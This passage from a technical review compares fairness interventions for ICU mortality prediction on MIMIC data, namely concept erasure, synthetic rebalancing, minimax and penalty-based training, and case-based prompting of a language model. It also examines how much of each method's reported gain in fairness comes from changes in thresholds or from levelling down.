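TC-LEACE recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy that the linear model lost with LEACE, without noticeably more conditional leakage to the best probe. Its linear guarantee held only approximately on new X-rays, partly because few patients had a tube without a pneumothorax. When He and colleagues fitted and tested both methods on the same X-rays, linear probes scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. This supports the theory, but nonlinear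 probes could still recover the erased information after either method.

### The likely cost in ranking

In the tests on faces, TC-LEACE had a clear advantage only for strongly associated pairs of attributes. Averaged over all pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Race and death are weakly associated in MIMIC-III, where mortality differs by 3.7 points between Black and White patients. He and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods for associations of that size. The mortality gap between the youngest and oldest patients is 16.2 points, which is in the range where TC-LEACE helped.

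He and colleagues also derive a formula that predicts LEACE's cost for a linear model. Suppose the model ranks patients with an AUROC of 0.86, both within and between groups, and that its scores follow normal distributions with equal variance. If d is the difference in death rates, the AUROC for distinguishing deaths in the higher-mortality group from survivors in the other group becomes

Φ((1 − d) × Φ⁻¹(0.86)).

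For the opposite pairing, 1 − d becomes 1 + d. Applied to MIMIC-III's death rates, the formula gives:

| Groups | Deaths in the higher-mortality group against survivors in the other | Opposite pairing | Change in AUROC for the two groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 0.851 | 0.869 | less than −0.001 in size |
| Aged 90 or more and aged 18 to 29 | 0.817 | 0.895 | about −0.014 |

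For race, the loss is too small for the benchmark's test set to detect. But the formula assumes that LEACE does not affect the ranking within each group, so the loss could be larger if the erased direction also carries information about kidney function or blood pressure. On the chest X-rays, 27% of the linear model's loss was within groups.

### The bound on errors and the cost in calibration

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under demographic parity, which complete erasure of race would enforce,

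error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

A group's error rate is at least the difference between the share of its patients the model flags and the share who die. If the model flags the same share f of two groups with death rates p₁ and p₂, their error rates add up to at least |f − p₁| + |f − p₂|, which is never less than |p₁ − p₂|. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) points out that at least one group must therefore have an error rate of |p₁ − p₂|/2 or more.

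With MIMIC-III's death rates, this bound is too low to matter:

| Groups | Lowest possible sum of error rates | Sum if the model predicts survival for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 3.7 points | 22.1 points |
| Aged 18 to 29 and aged 90 or more | 16.2 points | 27.4 points |

A model that predicts survival for everyone flags nobody, so it satisfies demographic parity and already meets the bound. The benchmark model is only slightly more accurate. The bound would restrict a nearly perfect mortality model, but current models are far from perfect.

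In practice, erasing a demographic attribute worsens ranking and calibration. If a representation is independent of race, any model that uses it alone gives Black and White patients the same average predicted risk. If that average matched the two groups' combined death rate of about 12.5%, the model would predict about 35% too many deaths among Black patients and slightly too few among White patients.

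The error is much worse for age. The average predicted risk for both the youngest and the oldest patients would be 14.7%, which is 2.6 times the actual death rate of the youngest and two-thirds that of the oldest. Adding age as a separate input could correct this but would restore the information erasure was meant to remove.

LEACE equalizes average linear scores across groups, but average predicted risks can still differ once the model converts those scores into probabilities if the scores are more spread out in one group.

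### Nonlinear erasure

To defeat every possible probe, an erasure method has to make the representation statistically independent of the attribute. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, show that the result can retain at most

H(R | A)

bits of information about the original representation R. This is the uncertainty about R that remains once the group A is known.

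Among the Black and White patients in the MIMIC-III mortality cohort, race carries only about 0.52 bits of information, so ideal erasure would lose no more than that. However, this limit is not always achievable, and it does not ensure that the retained information is useful for predicting death.

Three recent methods try to approach independence:

- LEOPARD, from Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keeps only those directions of a representation in which the groups have nearly the same distribution, not just the same average. Users choose how many directions to keep.
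- Obliviator, from Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trains a series of small networks. Each reduces a measure of nonlinear dependence on the attribute while trying to preserve other information.
- Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder whose decoder receives the attribute separately. The encoder therefore does not need to store it to reconstruct the input, and a penalty discourages it from doing so.

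All three teams removed gender from BERT representations of biographies and then predicted profession. The table also includes two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured the results in the first four rows, and Simai and colleagues measured those in the last three. The two studies may have used different classifiers, so small differences between their results mean little.

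| Method | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 of 768 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder of Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

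Always guessing the more common gender gives an accuracy of about 54%, so the newest method removed nearly all the gender information that the probes could find. It lowered profession accuracy by about 6 points. Earlier methods lowered it by 24 points or more, so much of the apparent loss from erasure came from the methods themselves.

The amount of useful information lost through erasure also depends on the model that produced the representation. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender removed less useful information with the newer language model DeepSeek than with BERT. They also found that more was lost when the data used to fit the eraser did not represent the wider population. In one test on tweets, they selected the data so that 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were in standard American English. Erasing dialect then removed more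 information about sentiment. An eraser fitted on one Boston hospital's patients could similarly remove more useful information when used elsewhere.

Erasure can also leave unequal errors. In another of Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests, LEOPARD kept 350 dimensions and reduced the typical recall gap between women and men from 0.156 to 0.104. Profession accuracy fell from 79.5% to 72.7%. KRaM reduced the gap further, to 0.065, but accuracy fell to 51.4%.

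Simai and colleagues' guarantee assumes that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of the erased attribute. Intensive-care data violate this assumption, since age and chronic illness differ between racial groups. In simulations, small violations did little damage, but the researchers warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee". Belrose and colleagues suspect that any method that blocks every nonlinear probe will also damage the representation unless researchers know in detail how the data arose, knowledge they lack for MIMIC-III.

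### The missing test on MIMIC-III

No published study seems to have tested LEACE, TC-LEACE or any of these nonlinear methods on MIMIC-III. The closest work is by Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, who subtracted bias directions from word vectors before training their models, rather than erasing race or sex from a finished representation of a patient.

Such a study would be feasible, but the small number of deaths would limit it. TC-LEACE would have to estimate one of its two directions from only about 157 deaths among Black patients in the benchmark's training data. In the test set, only about 28 Black and 260 White patients died. Among them, the AUROC of a probe for race would have a margin of error of about 0.11, so a score of 0.60 would be indistinguishable from chance. Among survivors, the margin would be about 0.04.

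## How rebalancing, constrained training and prompting compare

Researchers have also tried to reduce unequal error without hiding a patient's race, sex or age from the model. They have added artificial patients to the training data, changed what the model minimises during training, and given a language model better prompts. Fair Patient Model and FAME use versions of the first two approaches, reweighting patients or types of data. In several of these studies, much of the apparent gain in fairness comes from a change in how many patients the model flags.

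### Synthetic patients

When a group has too few patients for a model to learn from, researchers can generate artificial records like theirs. They usually use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces the records and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. But GANs can distort the groups they imitate. *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data* (Bhanot, Qi and colleagues, 2021) examined a published synthetic dataset, based on a MIMIC-III extract and designed to reproduce a study of race and 30-day mortality. The proportions of some demographic groups differed significantly between the real and synthetic data.

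Matching group proportions does not ensure that synthetic data represents each group accurately either. In a second dataset, a national survey of how people spend their time, Bhanot and colleagues found that the synthetic data matched the size of each group quite well but poorly reproduced the sleep patterns of people aged 75 or over.

In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the proportions of demographic groups in synthetic MIMIC-III data. They divided adult patients by sex, five racial categories and four age bands, then generated extra records for every group with fewer than 150 patients. They rejected records outside the range of the real data. They then used a classifier to try to distinguish each remaining batch from real patients in the same group, and kept the batch only if the classifier did badly. Finally, they retrained the GAN on the enlarged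 dataset and generated a new synthetic dataset.

They compared each group's share of the synthetic data, p_s, with its share of the real data, p_r, using

log disparity = log(p_s / p_r).

In the table, a group is well represented if the ratio p_s / p_r is between 0.9 and about 1.1, highly underrepresented if below 0.8, and highly overrepresented if above 1.25.

| Generator | Well represented, before and after | Highly underrepresented | Highly overrepresented |
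|---|---|---|---|
| MedGAN | 31 → 44 | 25 → 12 | 17 → 14 |
| HealthGAN | 25 → 47 (38 elsewhere in the paper) | 24 → 13 | 26 → 15 |
| CTGAN | 22 → 31 | 21 → 16 | 32 → 26 |

There are only 40 combinations of sex, race and age, so these counts probably also separate patients who died from those who survived.

All three generators improved, but the measure is an odd way to judge rebalancing, because a generator with a perfect score would reproduce MIMIC-III's own imbalance, in which 71% of patients are White. If MedEqualizer enlarges a group from 50 patients to 150, a GAN that copied the enlarged data perfectly would make that group about three times too common by this measure. The extra records may therefore help mainly by offsetting the generators' tendency to lose small groups. In a synthetic dataset as large as the real one, even a perfect generator would by chance miss the "well represented"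 range about a third of the time for a group of 100 patients.

Salarian and colleagues did not train a model on the new data to predict an outcome, so their experiment does not show whether MedEqualizer narrows any gap in recall or false alarms.

### Minimising the error of the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all patients, so large groups count most. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, instead look for the model h that solves

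minimise over h: the largest r_a(h) across all groups a,

where r_a(h) is the model's average error in group a. They consider only Pareto-optimal models, meaning those for which no alternative does better for one group without doing worse for another.

To find this model, they repeatedly minimise a weighted sum of the group errors,

Σ μ_a r_a(h), where the weights μ_a add up to 1.

After each round, the method raises the weight of every group whose error is at least as high as the lowest worst-group error reached so far. The model does not need a new patient's group as input.

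The test of the minimax method used the 10,000 most frequent words in MIMIC-III notes from the first 48 hours, as Chen, Johansson and Sontag had done. It divided patients into eight groups by age (under or over 55), race (White or nonwhite) and whether they died. Including the outcome is unusual, but the ordinary model performed very poorly for patients who died. Its accuracy in the worst group was 19.0%. Sampling all eight groups equally raised this to 66.8%, and the minimax method raised it to 72.6%. Overall accuracy fell from 89.5% to 79.4% with equal sampling and to 76.2% with the minimax method.

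An earlier paper, *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2019), breaks down accuracy by patient outcome for a closely related method, which chooses the Pareto-optimal model with the smallest gap between groups. Accuracy for patients who died is the same as recall, and accuracy for survivors is the share whom the model correctly left unflagged.

| Group in MIMIC-III | Share of patients | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Pareto-fair | Pareto-fair, then equalized-odds post-processing |
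|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survived, under 55, nonwhite | 5.7% | 99.1% | 86.3% | 83.4% | 71.6% |
| Survived, under 55, White | 13.3% | 98.8% | 86.3% | 83.2% | 71.8% |
| Survived, over 55, nonwhite | 12.9% | 97.5% | 76.5% | 71.4% | 71.3% |
| Survived, over 55, White | 56.7% | 97.9% | 79.0% | 74.6% | 72.1% |
| Died, under 55, nonwhite | 0.4% | 23.4% | 76.1% | 78.6% | 74.1% |
| Died, under 55, White | 0.9% | 32.6% | 80.1% | 83.3% | 73.6% |
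| Died, over 55, nonwhite | 1.8% | 21.4% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 71.2% |
| Died, over 55, White | 8.3% | 23.4% | 67.4% | 72.5% | 72.4% |

Most of the original gap, about 80 points, was between survivors and patients who died. The racial gaps were much smaller. Among patients over 55 who died, the ordinary model detected 21.4% of nonwhite patients and 23.4% of White patients. The gap was wider among younger patients, but the detection rate for younger nonwhite patients had a standard deviation of 9 points across test splits because so few of them died.

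Lowering the ordinary model's threshold could probably have achieved nearly the same result as equal sampling or Pareto-fair training. Averaged over the groups, the ordinary model detects 24% of deaths with a false-positive rate of 2%. Equal sampling detects 69% with a rate of 20%, and the Pareto-fair model detects 74% with a rate of 24%. If the risk scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, each result implies an AUROC of about 0.83. The three models therefore seem to rank patients about equally well and differ mainly in how many they flag. Per 1,000 patients, the Pareto-fair model detects about 57 more deaths than the ordinary one and raises about 195 more false alarms.

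The comparison with earlier methods is also uneven. Two of them reached worst-group accuracies of only 25% and 32%, but Martinez and colleagues applied both to age and race alone, so neither was set up to improve accuracy for patients who died.

Their theory has a consequence for methods that hide demographic information. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the best prediction for a record x under given weights is

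h(x) = Σ μ_a p(x | a) P(Y = 1 | x, a) / Σ μ_a p(x | a),

where p(x | a) is how common the record is in group a. Suppose a record is equally common in two groups, but 10% of such patients die in one group and 20% in the other. With equal weights, the model predicts 15%, which is wrong for both. If the record reveals the patient's group, the model can predict 10% or 20% as appropriate, and the two groups no longer compete. Erasing traces of race from a representation can therefore create a conflict that the original record did not have. This matters if, for example, the same pulse-oximeter reading indicates a different average oxygen level in Black and White patients.

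### Penalties for unequal predictions

Another approach keeps the average error but adds a penalty for unfairness:

loss = average error + λR.

Here R measures how unequal the predictions are, and λ sets how much this matters. For demographic parity, one choice of R is the sum over groups of

(average predicted risk in the group − average predicted risk overall)².

For equalized odds, the same comparison is made separately among patients with and without the outcome.

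Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested such penalties on data from 26,170 MIMIC-III patients, Stanford's hospital records and a large set of US insurance claims. They trained models for 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute, with six types of penalty and ten values of λ. Twelve of the combinations used MIMIC-III, with four outcomes (death in intensive care, death in hospital, a stay of more than three days and a stay of more than seven days) and three attributes (age, sex and race). They had to merge all MIMIC-III patients who were not White into "Other" because the smaller racial groups had too few outcomes.

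With few exceptions, penalties based on equalized odds, or on equal predictions among patients with the outcome, reduced performance in every group, and the reduction grew as λ increased. Calibration also tended to worsen. The effects of demographic-parity penalties varied more. For readmission at Stanford, one such penalty raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. In another Stanford test, a penalty meant to equalize predictions between women and men who were readmitted made those predictions slightly less equal.

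These examples come from Stanford, but Pfohl and colleagues describe the loss of performance within groups as nearly universal across their experiments. They acknowledge that setting a fixed limit on unfairness, instead of penalizing it, might reduce performance less.

A more complicated training method does not always beat a simple one. *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024) presents a method that trains one network on several tasks and selects among Pareto-optimal versions. For in-hospital mortality on MIMIC-III, reweighting the training patients gave similar results. Two other fairness methods had comparable ratios of flags between groups but lost more accuracy. However, the baseline was poor, with an AUROC of 0.603 and an accuracy of 86.6%, about what a model would score on the benchmark cohort by predicting survival for everyone. The baseline also showed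 bias on only one of the four attributes tested, marital status, so there was little unfairness to correct.

### Showing a language model similar errors

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so some researchers change only the prompt. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, using MIMIC-IV, not MIMIC-III. They asked Qwen3-32B, an open language model, to predict in-hospital death using data from the first day of intensive care, and tested it on 13,546 patients.

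The prompting method uses a collection of about 400 training patients for whom the model had been wrong, with about two false alarms for every missed death. For each new patient, a program searches this collection for people of similar age, sex and race, then picks the one with the most similar measurements. It adds that person's details and true outcome to the prompt. About 30% of patients have no sufficiently close match and get a standard prompt.

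| Method, on MIMIC-IV | AUROC | AUPRC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.806 | 0.497 | 72.5% |
| Instruction to ignore age, sex and ethnicity | 0.791 | 0.479 | 70.5% |
| Same instruction, plus step-by-step reasoning | 0.785 | 0.475 | 63.2% |
| Similar past error | 0.873 | 0.694 | 85.0% |
| XGBoost, trained on the same data | 0.866 | 0.548 | 72.4% |

The large gain in AUROC brings the language model level with XGBoost, a conventional classifier. But none of the other prompts includes an example patient, so the experiment does not show whether past errors help more than ordinary examples would.

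The fairness results are less encouraging than the headline figures. Zhang, Long and colleagues report that the gap in missed deaths between White and Black patients fell by more than 90%, from 5.8 points to 0.5. The rates for each group show how this happened:

| Share of deaths missed | Basic prompt | Similar past error |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Black | 19.3% | 24.8% |
| Asian | 24.3% | 22.2% |
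| Other | 33.6% | 27.5% |
| Women | 22.3% | 25.6% |
| Men | 30.6% | 25.9% |
| Aged 18 to 59 | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| Aged 60 or over | 32.3% | 29.6% |

The gap between Black and White patients closed because the model missed more deaths among Black patients, about 16 more in the test set if Black patients died at the average rate. The model did not improve for White patients. The gap between women and men closed partly because the model missed more deaths among women. The gap between White and Asian patients widened from 0.8 to 3.1 points, but this change amounts to less than one death because there were only about 22 deaths among Asian patients.

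These rates also contradict the overall results. If the model detected 85% of all deaths, it missed 15%, so it could not have missed at least 17% in every age group. The step-by-step prompt has the lowest overall recall in the first table, yet in the paper's group results it missed fewer deaths than the case-based prompt in all eight groups. One set of figures must be wrong, or the two must come from different thresholds or patients.

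The method also allows the model to use race in its predictions. In one published example, the model lowered the predicted risk of a 57-year-old Asian man from 55% to 45%, citing a tendency to overestimate risk in similar non-White patients. This might correct a real error, but it makes race an explicit reason for the prediction.

### A comparison whose ranking depends on the measure

Studies use different patients, models and thresholds, so comparing their results gives little evidence about which intervention is best. Al Noman and colleagues tested several interventions on the same MIMIC-IV task, predicting death in intensive care with an LSTM. The test set had 4,400 stays, of which 494 ended in death. They compared the ordinary model with versions that removed the protected attributes, reweighted the training patients, or rescaled the predicted risks to improve calibration.

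They also tested their own method. They divided patients into 30 combined groups by ethnicity, sex and insurance, and drew the same number of stays from each. They then froze the trained LSTM, leaving its representation unchanged, and fitted a new final classifier to this balanced sample. The sample must be small, because each group can contribute only as many stays as the smallest group has. If that group is as rare in the training data as in the test data, the sample has about 1,100 of the 17,883 training stays.

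At a threshold of 0.5, reweighting looked best by one measure and worst by another. It had high accuracy and AUROC and almost no false alarms in any group. But its typical recall across ethnic groups was only about 15% to 45%, compared with 70% to 96% for the other methods. The balanced classifier kept recall at around 80% or more in each insurance group and reduced false alarms:

| Insurance | False-positive rate, ordinary model | False-positive rate, balanced classifier |
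|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | 23% | 18% |
| Medicare | 31% | 23% |
| Other | 23% | 18% |

Reweighting's high AUROC suggests that it still ranked patients well and that a lower threshold would have restored much of its recall. As with the minimax method on MIMIC-III, some of the apparent difference between interventions therefore comes from how often they flag patients. A fairer comparison would set every method to the same overall false-positive rate and then compare recall between groups. Al Noman and colleagues do not choose a best method, because this would require deciding how much worse a missed death is than a false alarm.

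Averages for a single attribute also hid differences within combined groups. The table gives the balanced classifier's results for the larger groups and for Black men on Medicare.

| Group in MIMIC-IV | Stays | Deaths | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, Medicare | 113 | 18 | 94% | 12% |
| Black women, other insurance | 106 | 5 | 40% | 19% |
| Black men, Medicare | 81 | 11 | 73% | 20% |
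| White women, Medicare | 680 | 86 | 71% | 22% |
| White women, other insurance | 543 | 41 | 68% | 15% |
| White men, Medicare | 797 | 101 | 78% | 23% |
| White men, other insurance | 817 | 64 | 73% | 19% |
| "Other" ethnicity, women, Medicare | 129 | 24 | 92% | 37% |
| "Other" ethnicity, women, other insurance | 117 | 27 | 96% | 21% |
| "Other" ethnicity, men, Medicare | 153 | 26 | 100% | 34% |
| "Other" ethnicity, men, other insurance | 207 | 27 | 100% | 23% |

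Recall was 80.5% for Black patients as a whole. The most striking contrast, between Black women on Medicare and Black women with other insurance, is based on few deaths. The model detected 17 of 18 deaths in the first group and 2 of 5 in the second. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is weak evidence for a pair picked from 30 groups. The differences in recall between the four White groups could also be due to chance.

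The differences in false-positive rates are better supported because they are calculated from survivors, who far outnumber the patients who died. Among White patients, the rate was 15% for women with other insurance and 23% for men on Medicare, a gap more than three times its standard error. Medicare patients had higher rates in most of these comparisons, probably because they are older and have higher predicted risks. The high rates in the "Other" category are consistent with Edhi and colleagues' finding that a mortality model had more false positives among patients of unknown race in MIMIC-III.

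### Worsening predictions for the better-served group

A gap can close because the worse-served group gets better predictions or because the better-served group gets worse ones. Philosophers call the second case levelling down. In this invented example, the false-positive rate is the same throughout:

| Model | Deaths missed in group 1 | Deaths missed in group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
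| Minimax | 25% | 32% | 7 points |
| Equal error | 32% | 32% | 0 |

The minimax model performs worse than the ordinary model for group 1 and better for group 2. A model with equal error across groups performs even worse for group 1 than the minimax model does, and no better for any other group.

Martinez and colleagues call this last step unnecessary harm and prove that it can never help any group. If a model has the same error in every group, that error is also its worst-group error, so it is at least as high as the minimax model's worst-group error. Every group therefore does at least as well under the minimax model. The proof concerns true average error and assumes that the recorded outcomes are trustworthy.

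When Martinez and colleagues applied equalized-odds post-processing to their Pareto-fair model on MIMIC-III, the largest gap between groups shrank from 17.1 to 13.1 points, but accuracy fell in all eight groups. Per 1,000 patients, the model raised about 36 more false alarms and detected one or two fewer deaths. Doctors, whose first duty is to avoid harming patients, would find this hard to defend.

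One remaining argument for equal error is that it gives developers an incentive to improve predictions for the worst-served group, as Hardt and colleagues argue, but patients bear the harm until someone makes that improvement.

The argument for discarding some correct alerts is stronger when patients compete for a scarce resource. Suppose a hospital's specialist team can visit only 20 flagged patients a day. If the model detects more of group 1's deaths, group 1 gets more of the visits. Removing some of group 1's flags frees visits for group 2, so the change may help group 2 even though the model's error rates do not show the benefit. A hospital that can respond to every alert does not have this reason to discard correct ones.

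Martinez and colleagues leave the choice to policymakers and recommend starting from the minimax model even if the law requires equal error. Pfohl and colleagues argue that fairness criteria alone are not enough to make this choice, because a model's benefit depends on what doctors do with its predictions. They would judge a model by its effect on patients' health and on existing inequalities, and accept that the right decision may be to use no model.

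The better-served group is also not always the socially advantaged one. With the basic prompt on MIMIC-IV, the language model missed fewer deaths among Black patients than among White patients, and closing that gap removed Black patients' advantage. Levelling down could not be justified there as a remedy for past discrimination.
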